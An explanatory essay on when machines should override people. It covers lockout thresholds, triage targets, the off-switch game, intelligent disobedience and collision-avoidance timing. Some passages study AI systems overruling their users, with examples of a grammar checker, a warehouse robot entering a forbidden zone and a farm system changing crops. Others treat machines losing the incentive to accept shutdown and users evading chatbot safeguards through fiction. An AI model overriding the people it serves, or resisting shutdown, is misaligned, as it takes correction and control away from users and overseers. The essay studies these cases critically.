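The law is still in force, but it has no effect on new cars yet. NHTSA was supposed to issue the final rule by November 2024, with up to three more years if it could not meet the legal requirements for a safety standard. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, reported in October 2026 that the agency had not yet issued regulations. Even supporters expect no decision until 2027 or later, and carmakers would have two or three years after that to comply.

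Congress could still intervene. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to remove the funding. In June its Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania introduced a separate repeal bill in July, McGreevy reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (2026). Repeal will probably become harder in January 2027. Democrats gained 47 House seats in the November elections, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, and only four Democrats had voted with Massie.

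### Separating the facts from the values

The main factual disagreement is over the technology's accuracy. MADD says the technology already exists, and lists suppliers such as Seeing Machines and Smart Eye, whose cameras monitor drivers for signs of alcohol. Smart Eye's system is due to appear in two Japanese car models in 2028. NHTSA replies that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit, and that it knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9% accuracy. Both statements can be true, because a product can detect many drunk drivers and still be wrong too often to control a car. Tests could settle this, but NHTSA is still developing the equipment for them, including a device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

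A rough calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. NHTSA estimates that drunk-driving deaths cost society about $165 billion in 2023, at around $14.1 million per death. Dividing this by 127 million impaired trips makes B about $1,300 per trip prevented. The last column of the table gives the average cost of a wrong lockout at which the system would do as much harm as good.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct lockouts a year | Wrong lockouts a year | Predictive value | Break-even cost of a wrong lockout |
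|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 126 million | 2.3 billion | 5% | $72 |
| 99.9% | 127 million | 227 million | 36% | $730 |
| 99.99% | 127 million | 23 million | 85% | $7,300 |

A wrong lockout may mean a taxi fare and a late arrival, or a missed flight or lost shift. The average cost could plausibly be above $72, but is much less likely to be above $730. On these figures, a 99.9% detector would probably be worth having, even though most of its lockouts would be mistakes, while a 99% detector probably would not. The case for the lockout looks strong at the false-positive rate in the bottom row, which is the rate the carmakers offered as a warning.

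The calculation leaves out injuries and damage, which lowers its estimate of B. It also assumes that every lockout prevents the trip, which raises the estimate. Some drunk drivers would borrow an older car instead, though how many is another factual question.

Nobody knows how often cases like Self's occur, but researchers could estimate it by asking how often people use their cars to escape danger or reach a hospital. If the 99.9% detector prevented all 12,429 deaths but one wrong lockout in 18,000 led to a death, it would kill about as many people as it saved. If the figure were one in a million, it would cause about 227 deaths a year.

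People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about values, and testing the sensor would not settle that disagreement. One person may see a sober driver's lost evening as a minor inconvenience next to a death. Another may think that blocking a sober owner from driving wrongs that owner, however little a taxi would cost. Some would say that a harm the government causes by mandating a machine is worse than an equal harm caused by a drunk driver.

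Objections about privacy and price do not depend on the threshold, because they apply to every car, including those that never lock anyone out. They matter when deciding whether to install the system at all. MADD says that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share drivers' data, and that a breath-based system would initially cost $150 to $200 per car.

Congress wrote the legal alcohol limit into the law and asked for accurate detection, but did not say how many sober drivers the system may stop by mistake. NHTSA has not decided either. That leaves a public value judgement to an agency that is mainly treating the problem as technical.

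### Trauma care's published targets

Trauma care has had explicit targets for both errors for years. Paramedics have to decide quickly whether to take an injured person to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients who end up at an ordinary hospital, and over-triage as the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries who go to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The targets are at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* (2025) attributes the same two figures to the trauma committee of the American College of Surgeons.

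The gap between the targets reflects a judgement about B and C. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults were 25% less likely to die within a year if treated at a top-level trauma centre. Unnecessary trips to these centres use up scarce beds and staff but rarely harm the patient, who arrives at a better-equipped hospital than they need. A policy that accepts many more unnecessary trips to avoid missed injuries in effect sets a threshold, which outsiders can read and dispute.

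In 2011 the guideline's panel used a more direct threshold, adding a new sign of serious injury only if at least 20% of the patients who showed it were seriously injured. By the formula, 20% implies that B is four times C. The 2021 panel dropped this test because that percentage, the sign's predictive value, depends on how common serious injuries are, which makes studies hard to compare. The panel now accepts a sign with a likelihood ratio of at least 2, or a similar result on another statistical measure. For example, a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure has a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 85%, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.5.

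The new test makes the evidence easier to compare, but it no longer shows how the panel weighs the two errors. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 5% probability to about 10%, and a 30% probability to about 46%. B and C still determine whether either updated probability is high enough to act on.

Trauma systems have found their targets very hard to meet. In the review that Newgard and colleagues cite, under-triage ranged from 14% to 34% and over-triage from 12% to 31%. The services stayed within the lenient limit on over-triage but missed the strict 5% limit on under-triage, although they say that missed injuries matter more. Sending more borderline patients to trauma centres would raise over-triage to its limit, but probably would not get under-triage down to 5%. According to the Taipei study, no trauma system covering all hospitals in its area meets the under-triage guidelines while keeping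 over-triage acceptable.

The gains from a change can also fade. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) reports on 281,268 patients in one regional system. Under-triage fell by 15.2% as soon as new criteria came in, but then rose by 2.4% a year for five years, undoing most of the improvement.

Anyone who borrows such a target has to check which group the percentage refers to. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* (2019) examined when hospitals call out a full trauma team. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients did not get one. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients without a full team, which appears to meet the 5% target, but 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. The second figure, which equals 100% minus the sensitivity, is the one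 that matters to someone with a severe injury.

A target that suits ambulances can also be absurd elsewhere. A car lockout that wrongly stopped 35% of unimpaired trips would do so 79 billion times a year. *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), the American College of Surgeons' standards manual, requires trauma centres to review their over- and under-triage rates when they call out trauma teams. That practice would transfer better than the target, and legislators could ask carmakers to report both kinds of error too.

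### Where the formula can mislead

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 10% of the situations a system rates at 10% should be emergencies. Suppose that B is nine times C, so the system acts at 10%, but only 2% of the situations it rates at 10% are emergencies. Acting in those situations will lose 0.8C on average, even though the designer calculated the threshold correctly. Calibration is especially hard to check at very low thresholds. At 0.1%, a tester would need about 10,000 situations to see ten emergencies.

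The designer also has to be consistent about which event p refers to. It could be the chance that a locked-out driver is drunk, which is 36% with the 99.9% detector. B is then the value of preventing a drunk trip, about $1,300, which is low because most drunk trips end safely. Or p could be the chance of a fatal crash, about 1 in 28,000, with B at $14.1 million. Both pairs give roughly the same answer. But multiplying the $1,300 by the chance of a crash counts that chance twice and makes drunk driving seem barely worth preventing.

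Djulbegovic and colleagues identify the same error in medicine, where doctors often define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. For example, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot only when a new clot appears. For patients who have already had a clot, they compare the risk of another with the harm of the treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, it would be worth taking when the risk of a clot was above 2.5%. The threshold would double to 5% for a patient who considered a serious bleed twice as bad as a clot.

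That patient can set the threshold because she receives both the benefit and the harm. With a car lockout, the harm falls on a sober driver who misses work, and the benefit goes to a stranger whom a drunk driver would have hit. The formula adds the harm and the benefit together as if one person received both.

An average can also hide how unevenly errors fall. An average of one wrong lockout per driver per year could mean none for most drivers and dozens for someone with an eye condition that the camera misreads. Errors are also uneven in trauma care, where Newgard and colleagues report that under-triage reaches 51% among children and that half of seriously injured older adults receive treatment outside trauma centres. One remedy is to set an overall threshold and also limit how often the system may wrongly stop any one person or group.

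Some harms are hard to quantify, but leaving them out of C sets them at zero, which is probably the worst estimate available. C should include drivers' loss of trust in the system after a false alarm, the humiliation of being treated as drunk in front of one's children, and the lack of any way to object. In Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026), Massie asks how a driver is supposed to appeal the car's decision.

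Using the formula in reverse can help show what supporters and opponents of a proposed system must believe. Anyone who supports a lockout with a 36% predictive value must think that preventing one drunk trip justifies at least 1.8 wrong lockouts. Anyone who rejects one with an 85% predictive value because of its errors must think that one wrong lockout is worse than allowing five drunk trips. Voters and legislators can argue about these comparisons without first agreeing on the dollar value of an hour of freedom.

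## Treating the person's own choice as evidence

A system usually uses sensors such as radars and cameras to estimate the probability of an emergency, which it then compares with its threshold. But people's senses are often better than these sensors. A driver who carries on towards a possible obstacle may have seen that it is only a plastic bag. Her decision is evidence about whether there is an emergency, and a system that ignores it wastes useful information.

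This reason for respecting a choice differs from those in debates about paternalism. A competent patient's refusal binds a doctor even if the doctor knows far more about the illness, whereas the driver's choice counts here only as evidence that there is no obstacle.

### Updating on what the driver does

Suppose that a car's sensors give even odds of an obstacle ahead, and the driver presses the accelerator. Attentive drivers do this 1 time in 50 when there is an obstacle and 1 time in 2 when there is not. (These figures are invented.) The system can combine the two pieces of evidence using odds:

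1. The sensors put the odds of an obstacle at 1 to 1.
2. The likelihood ratio of the driver's action is 1/50 divided by 1/2, which is 1/25.
3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 25.
4. Odds of 1 to 25 are a probability of 1/26, or about 4%.

A car with a 10% threshold would have braked on the sensor readings alone, but it should now hold back.

If the driver is unconscious, her foot is as likely to press the accelerator with an obstacle ahead as without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, the estimate stays at 50%, and the car should brake. The decision therefore depends on whether the driver is paying attention, so a camera that tracks her eyes could be as useful as a better radar. Even a little doubt about her attention can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she is not looking, and that inattentive drivers press the accelerator half the time whatever is ahead. The pedal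 would then go down 6.8% of the time when there is an obstacle, instead of 2%. Pressing it would lower the probability of an obstacle only to 12%, so the car should still brake.

The figures for drivers also have to come from similar conditions. Sensor readings are often uncertain in fog or darkness, when drivers make more mistakes too. A designer who measured drivers' reactions in daylight would trust drivers too much at night.

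### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine should leave a decision to a person. It models a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0. The action's value may be positive or negative, and only she knows which.

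If the person is rational, meaning that she stops the action exactly when its value is negative, waiting is never worse on average than the robot's other options. It is better on average if the robot thinks the value could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel, and it treats every value of the booking between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

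The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however much is at stake. In the first case, asking is worth 15.4, which is still more than booking. In the second case, asking is worth 36.4, which is less than the 40 from booking, so the assistant should book without asking. Neth points out that Alice's answer can also mislead the assistant if it mishears her.

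Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme example of an unreliable person, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Deferring works best when the machine is uncertain about what the person wants and the person chooses well. However, a machine with too little confidence is ineffective, and an overconfident one is hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

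The game is a poor model of some overrides because it assumes that waiting does no harm. Unlike an assistant that can wait for Alice to answer, a car two seconds from a wall has no time to ask its driver. Her current behaviour, such as where she is looking and what her feet are doing, may be the only evidence of what she wants that the car can get in time.

### When each side knows something different

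The original game also assumes that the person has all the machine's information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and proves that a side with all the other's information can make the decision alone. An unconscious pilot has no information to add, so a ground-collision system can act without him. More often, each side has information that the other lacks. A car's radar may detect a lorry through fog, while the driver knows that a police officer has just waved her on.

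Their main example involves deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
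| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average score of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, because the worst outcome with legacy code is mild. So it can be right for a machine to act without asking even when the person is perfectly rational.

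However, if the assistant could say which kind of code it had, the user could decide correctly every time and the average would rise to 2. This is a good argument for warnings that describe the hazard, if there is time to give them, because a driver who hears only a chime doesn't know what the radar has detected.

### Orders from people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of her orders, and can then follow an order or do something else. If she never makes a mistake, the best robot always obeys. If she does, a robot that infers her preferences correctly can outperform an obedient one, whose results are only as good as her orders. The eventual gain is larger when she makes more mistakes, but the robot learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

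This result can reverse if the robot has the wrong model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the person preferences that depended on ten factors. A robot whose model left out some of these factors disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant factors did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. A missing factor could be serious in the drunk-driving lockout, where a system that measures only alcohol would stop a drunk person from driving away from an attacker, even though that might be the safest choice.

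They also propose a way to detect a poor model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether its model contains any preferences that would make each order sensible. If it often finds none, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but think robots should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

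### When a machine may take over from a driver

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) ask when a car should take authority from its driver without being told to. They compare warnings with automatic action in two situations.

In the first case, the car in front brakes hard and the driver does not respond. The system has to detect both the danger and her failure to brake. If it detects the first 95% of the time and the second 98% of the time (invented figures), automatic braking prevents about 93% of the crashes. A warning also requires her to react. If she reacts in time 80% of the time, it prevents only 74%. Automatic braking always prevents at least as many crashes as a warning, but its false positives are more dangerous.

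In the second situation, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The system has to infer her intention early, perhaps from glances at the side mirror, which is harder than detecting whether she is braking. It can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore her steering for a moment. Ignoring her steering prevents the most crashes, but it also stops her from making a safe lane change if the system is wrong.

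Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes. The researchers suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist if it stops them from doing something they want to do.

That resistance may be reasonable. A driver who has not braked may have missed the danger, so her inaction is weak evidence that the road is safe. But a driver who has checked her mirror and begun to steer has probably looked at the next lane, so her action is much better evidence that it is clear, unless the other car is in her blind spot. The analysis uses the driver's behaviour to decide whether she needs help, but not to revise the estimate of whether the lane is clear. A system that revised this estimate would block fewer lane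 changes.

Inagaki and Sheridan still consider some automatic takeovers indispensable. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. But a driver who is distracted or has only half a second to react is not really in control.

### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to refuse commands that would put their handler in danger, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* describes how a handler and dog cross a road. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn or run a red light, and stays put if crossing is unsafe. According to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025), trainers teach this after the dog has mastered basic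 guiding. They stage hazards such as a reversing car, have the handler give a command, and reward the dog for refusing when it should.

When a blind handler tells his guide dog to cross a road, the command is good evidence about where he wants to go and how the traffic sounds. It is almost no evidence of whether a quiet car is coming, because he cannot hear the car and would give the same command either way. The dog can therefore disobey him without doubting his judgement.

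Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, challenge researchers to build a robot that can do the same. In their example, a blind person wants to cross a road and does not know that a car is coming. The robot stops, and he says "hop up", the usual command for getting a stalled guide dog moving. The robot needs to go through five steps:

1. **Standing goals.** It has goals that always apply, such as keeping the handler safe.
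2. **Immediate goals.** It works out what he wants now, which is to reach a particular place.
3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how he intends to get there. There may be several crossings nearby, and he has chosen this one.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares the plan with the standing goals and finds that stepping forward would put him in danger.
5. **Mediation.** It decides what to do about the conflict. It might wait for the car to pass or lead him to another crossing.

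The middle steps distinguish this from a simple safety limit. Mirsky and Stone do not count a wheelchair that refuses to hit a wall as an example, because it does not reason about where its user wants to go. A robot that does reason about this can look for another way to get the user there. But it can make a mistake at any step, and if it misunderstands the plan, it may block a safe route.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes what disobedience could look like at six levels of autonomy.

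| Level | What the system does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Follows a fixed program | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1: Support | Assists with a person's task | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: Occasional | Handles defined subtasks alone | A robot vacuum refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
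| 3: Limited | Works alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: Full, within constraints | Works alone, but people can override it | A warehouse robot enters a forbidden zone in an emergency |
| 5: Full | Works alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, while one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3 because it briefly controls where they both go.

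Some of the other examples are harder to defend. Mirsky says the user of a level 1 system has the final decision on a correction, but the grammar checker overrules its user. The warehouse robot breaks a rule that its designers may have set for a reason the robot cannot detect. Changing a farm's crop is not an emergency measure. Mirsky recommends starting with cooperative settings such as guide robots, with clear limits on what the machine may do, and thinks human designers should keep ultimate control.

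### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) turns the guide-dog example into a mathematical model. A leader, such as a blind person, proposes an action, and a follower, such as a robot, either obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader can propose something else. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal immediately but cannot tell harmful actions from other ones, while the follower can tell all of them apart.

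The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one, so its best strategy is to obey unless the action is harmful. The central result is that if a safe path to the goal exists, two players who use their best strategies will reach the goal in a finite number of steps. This holds even if the follower gets no reward for reaching the goal.

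If there is no safe path, the players are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. The leader stays safe but makes no progress, like a person whose robot guide refuses every way off a traffic island. The follower scores well in a trap because it gains a point each time it blocks a harmful proposal. A company that judged its override by how many dangerous actions it blocked could create a similar incentive.

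The result depends on the strong assumptions that the follower always knows which actions are harmful and that the world does not change while the players decide. A follower with perfect knowledge has no false positives or false negatives, so it needs no threshold. The game shows that disobedience need not stop people from reaching their goals, but it does not show how often a real machine should disobey. Hornig and Mirsky recognise this gap and note that a faulty follower could obey a command that harms the leader.

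### If the machine is wrong

One objection to intelligent disobedience is that the machine's confidence may be misplaced. It disobeys only when its assessment conflicts with the person's choice, so errors in its model matter most in those cases. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programming errors remove a machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Neth adds that real machines can at best approximate the ideal reasoning that the off-switch result assumes, so the result may not hold for them.

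Mirsky warns that people could also exploit a system's ability to disobey by turning it against the system's own safeguards. She observes that users already get around chatbots' safeguards by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and suggests a second layer of protection around the disobedience itself.

A guide dog that always obeyed would lead its handler in front of the car the handler had not heard, so blind obedience would not solve the problem. Carey suggests relying on fewer assumptions, so that a shutdown command might work as long as one small, verified component works, even if the rest of the machine's model is wrong. This would limit the damage from misplaced confidence, although he finds that simple ways of building such a guarantee also have difficulties.

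In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should give reasons for any refusal so that the user can judge whether it has made a mistake. They would let people overrule a refusal if the danger is only to themselves, but not if it is to others, who have not agreed to the risk. Yet they say that the handler of a robot guide dog should not be able to order it into the path of a car. The two positions are compatible if the handler can insist only once he knows about the car, much as Mill would let the man cross the bridge once he had understood the warning.

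Restricting disobedience to cases where the machine has information the person lacks would also help. A robot guide's refusal to cross is strongly justified when it detects a car the handler hasn't heard, but much less justified when the handler knows about the car and the only question is whether there is time to cross. The designer would still have to verify that the robot can detect cars reliably.

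### If people stop taking care

The other main objection is that people may become careless if they expect a machine to stop them. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) notes concerns that drivers trust vehicle automation more as they use it, and may become less able to respond to critical events.

Carelessness would also make people's choices less useful as evidence. Suppose that drivers who rely on automatic braking press the accelerator 1 time in 10 when there is an obstacle, instead of 1 time in 50. In the earlier example, pressing it would lower the probability of an obstacle only to 17%, instead of to 4%. The car would have to override its drivers more often, partly because they had learned to depend on it.

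Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how well the system works. If an override prevents 90% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, drivers would have to get into ten times as many dangerous situations to cancel the benefit. If it prevents only 30%, an increase of about 43% would be enough. Carelessness is therefore a much stronger objection to a mediocre system than to a very good one.

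Training may help people use these systems better. Muslim and Itoh (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, gave drivers long-term simulator training with a system that could take over to avoid a collision. The drivers adapted to it more easily, and their performance and safety improved. But this does not show that they would still be careful after years of ordinary driving, and few car buyers would accept much training.

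Guide-dog teams reduce inattention by giving the handler a job that the dog does not do. The Seeing Eye makes the handler responsible for listening to the traffic and choosing when to say "forward", though the dog can veto the decision. Drivers likewise have more reason to stay attentive if the car leaves ordinary braking to them and intervenes only in rare emergencies.

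## Deciding how long to wait before acting

A car that detects a stopped lorry can brake immediately or wait another second. In that second the driver may brake, the lorry may pull away, or the radar may get a clearer reading. But the car will also be closer to the lorry, so braking will be less likely to prevent a crash.

A system can wait only until the last safe moment. That moment depends on the intervention as well as the hazard, since a car with better brakes can start braking later. The system has to decide before then, because its sensors and brakes take time to respond and its estimate of the distance may be wrong. The chance of success tends to fall gradually as the system waits, so the designer has to choose how high it must be for a moment to count as safe.

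### When another second is worth it

Suppose that a car meets 100 situations, each with a 20% chance of a crash. In 20 of them, the driver will crash unless the car brakes. In the other 80, the driver will react in time or the hazard will move. Suppose also that preventing a crash does nine times as much good as braking needlessly does harm.

If the car waits one second, 60 of the 80 harmless situations resolve themselves, and the car still recognises 19 of the 20 emergencies. The table shows the net benefit, in units of one needless intervention, if late braking works 90% or 60% of the time. All the figures are invented.

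| Choice | Crashes prevented | Needless interventions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Wait, if late braking works 90% of the time | 17.1 | 20 | 134 |
| Wait, if late braking works 60% of the time | 11.4 | 20 | 83 |

Waiting is better in the second row and worse in the third. The two choices are equally good when late braking works about 70% of the time.

With these values the threshold is 10%, so a car following the threshold formula would have braked at once. The formula compares braking now with never braking, and leaves out the option of deciding a second later. That option is valuable only if the car's next reading could change its decision.

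### How ground-collision systems wait

Automatic ground-collision avoidance waits as long as it safely can before acting. LeClair and colleagues' certification roadmap for small civilian aircraft has three tenets, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Regulators must make sure the system rarely does anything unsafe and rarely bothers the pilot before they consider how many crashes it prevents.

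The proposed limits for the first two tenets are very different. Errors that create a risk of collision should occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours en route, or once in 10,000 near airports. The goal for nuisance activations is once in 1,000 hours for an aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. An aircraft that flies continuously close to the mountains could have one every ten hours.

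Whether an automatic recovery is a nuisance depends mainly on timing. In the roadmap, a typical nuisance activation happens "earlier than desired, but for predictable reasons". If an activation comes much too early because of an error, such as a mistake in the terrain database, the roadmap treats it as a more serious failure.

The system works in four phases:

1. **Detection.** It predicts several paths that the aircraft could take and checks them against a map of the terrain.
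2. **Alert.** It chooses an escape manoeuvre and shows the pilot that it is about to act. LeClair and colleagues advise against a sound at this stage, because the sound could become a nuisance itself.
3. **Activation.** The autopilot climbs and steers away from the terrain, with visual and spoken warnings. The pilot may have to adjust the engine power.
4. **Handing back control.** Once the terrain is no longer a threat, the system ends the manoeuvre and tells the pilot whether the autopilot is still on. Depending on the design, the autopilot stays on until the pilot disconnects it, switches itself off, or returns to whatever it was doing before.

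The system can decide when to activate based on the available reaction time, which is how long the pilot still has to start a recovery that would clear the ground. US Air Force flight testers consider more than 8 seconds routine. They rate the risk as medium below 4 seconds and high below 2.5, and they require a trusted automatic recovery system below 1.5. "High" means the chance of a crash is more than 1 in 1,000, though nobody has validated these probabilities statistically.

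Those figures are for alert test pilots who have planned the dive. For a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger, LeClair and colleagues consider activation at 4 to 10 seconds acceptable, based on limited flight tests. The level of danger at a given number of seconds therefore depends on who is flying.

They also propose that the system's chance of success must exceed an average pilot's chance of disaster at that moment. Taken literally, this rule is far too lenient. If 1 pilot in 1,000 would crash, a system that worked 1% of the time would pass. Their worked example makes more sense because it requires the system to fail less often than the pilot would.

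In that example, 999 of every 1,000 activations would still interrupt a pilot who was going to recover anyway. Activating at that point is worthwhile only if a crash is at least 999 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up. That is plausible when the pull-up is just a brief climb away from a mountain, but the high share of unnecessary activations is why designers want to wait until the danger is greater.

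### Why a stronger manoeuvre allows a later one

An F-16's ground-collision avoidance system can wait until the last instant to act because it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Certified civilian autopilots generally command less than 2g.

A simplified calculation shows how much the strength of a pull-up affects how long a system can wait. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at 50 metres a second and can start pulling up instantly. In a 2g pull, 1g supports the aircraft's weight and the other 1g slows the descent, so the aircraft needs about 128 metres of height to stop descending. A 5g pull has 4g left to slow the descent and needs only about 32 metres. The last safe moment to start pulling up is therefore about 2.6 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground with the weaker pull, and about 0.6 seconds before with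 the stronger one.

A conscious pilot may well start pulling up during those extra two seconds, and then the system doesn't need to intervene. LeClair and colleagues conclude from military experience that the system should pull about as hard as a pilot would in a manual recovery. If it can only pull gently, it has to act while the pilot still has plenty of time to recover by hand.

This seemed a serious obstacle for small aircraft, but the researchers' own tests suggest that a gentler pull may be enough if the system can choose between several escape routes. The experimental system avoided terrain in re-creations of real crashes and had few nuisance activations, but it flew for only 61.3 hours, which is far too short to confirm a rate of one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours.

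The military system has a much longer record. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014.

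Counts like these depend on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is sometimes hard to doubt. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. As his F-16 headed for the ground, the system began to level the wings and pull up. He came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

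Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Calculating when to alert: ACAS X

Large airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, so these instructions are warnings rather than overrides. The designers must still time them late enough to limit unnecessary ones and early enough to leave time for the manoeuvre to work.

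Engineers built TCAS, the older aircraft collision-avoidance system, by adjusting its rules by hand over many years. By the time Kochenderfer (2010) proposed a replacement, the reasons for some of those rules had been lost. His method weighs the disruption caused by an alert against the harm of a collision, and it became the basis of a newer system, ACAS X.

The designers describe every situation that two aircraft could be in, list the instructions the system could give, and estimate what would happen next in each case, rather than choosing a number of seconds. These estimates have to be probabilities because the sensors are imperfect and pilots vary in how they behave (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

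Then the designers assign penalties. The largest is for a near mid-air collision, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists smaller penalties for giving an instruction, strengthening it and reversing it. A computer finds the option with the lowest expected penalty in each situation by working backwards in time, a method called dynamic programming. It stores the results in a table, which the aircraft uses during flight.

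An invented example shows why the calculation starts at the last opportunity to act and works backwards. Two aircraft are on course to collide, and the system has three opportunities to give an alert. A collision carries a penalty of 100 and an alert carries a penalty of 2. Each time the system waits, there is a 50% chance that the aircraft turn away from each other without help. The chance of a collision after an alert is zero if the system gives it at the first opportunity, 1% at the second and 10% at the third.

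| Chances left | Expected cost of alerting | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 10% of 100 = 12 | 50% of 100 = 50 | Alert |
| 2 | 2 + 1% of 100 = 3 | 50% of 12 = 6 | Alert |
| 3 | 2 | 50% of 3 = 1.5 | Wait |

The penalty for waiting in each row depends on the best choice in the row above, so the calculation has to start with the last chance to act. The system should wait once and then alert if the aircraft are still converging. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.5, it should alert immediately. If the penalty were 10, it should wait until the last chance.

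The penalties ACAS X assigns to collisions and alerts only partly reflect a judgement about how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent a collision. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson describe how the designers first optimised the system for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it to behave acceptably in operation. An outsider cannot easily tell from the final values which part reflects a value judgement and which part made the system behave well in tests.

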